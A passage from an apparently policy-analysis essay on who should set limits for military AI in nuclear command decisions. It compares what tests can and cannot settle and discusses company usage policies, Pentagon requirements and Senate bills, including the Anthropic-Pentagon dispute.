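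A test could show that the model applied the figure of 1,500 correctly every time, but not that the figure was right. Even the casualty estimates rest on models of a kind of war that has never happened. The requirement would therefore have to name the person who sets the value, or forbid the model to rank the options. Forbidding the ranking seems better, because a president who chose the figure in peacetime might not accept it during an attack.

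Other parts of the requirement have the same difficulty:

| Question | What a test can show | What someone with authority must decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the attack real? | How often the stated probabilities match known cases | How sure is sure enough to kill millions of people |
| Is the list of options complete? | Whether it matches the approved plan | What belongs in the plan |
| Is a strike lawful? | Whether the model cites the right rules | Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive |
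| May the staff use the model at all? | Its error rate in exercises | Who answers for advice that turns out to be wrong |

A model with no errors in the middle column would still leave every question in the right-hand column open.

### Who should set the limits

Companies know how their models fail, and they can write a limit into a contract within weeks. But they answer to shareholders rather than voters, and they profit from the sales that their policies govern. They may also be unable to tell whether a customer complies. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. A comment from the University of Oxford (2026) describes usage policies as an attempt to make up for missing institutional rules, and cites the dispute as evidence of the policies' shortcomings.

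The military is well placed to write detailed requirements because it knows the missions and has the secret data, but its judgement of its own work is less convincing when its leaders want speed. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to work with Strategic Command on risk assessments for nuclear systems. Hegseth has ordered the same office to measure how fast it deploys AI, so staff who report each month on the speed of projects would also have to slow them down.

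Congress moves slowly, and few of its members could judge an error limit for a track summariser, but it can bind every supplier and the next administration as well as this one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects that the rules now come from ad hoc bargaining. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, also wants Congress to settle who sets the guardrails. They are right about the largest questions, such as whether a machine may ever decide on a nuclear strike. The answer shouldn't depend on which company won a contract or who runs the Pentagon.

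A sensible division of responsibility would follow the difference between the two requirements above. Congress would decide which choices belong to people and require independent tests. The military would write and approve the detailed requirement for each system, and the supplier would disclose known failures and remain free to decline the work. Suppliers are less free to decline than they were, because a company that insists on limits now risks the supply-chain designation that an appeals court upheld in September.

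Congress has started on its share of the work. Besides the ban on AI launch decisions, the Senate committee's draft would write the Pentagon's existing reviews of autonomous weapons into law, so the department could no longer drop them by changing its own policy. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, which leaves step 6 open. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that senators from both parties introduced in October on commercial models already in military use. The bill would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but the accompanying guidance would be voluntary.

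All these rules depend on people who can run the tests. The Senate draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
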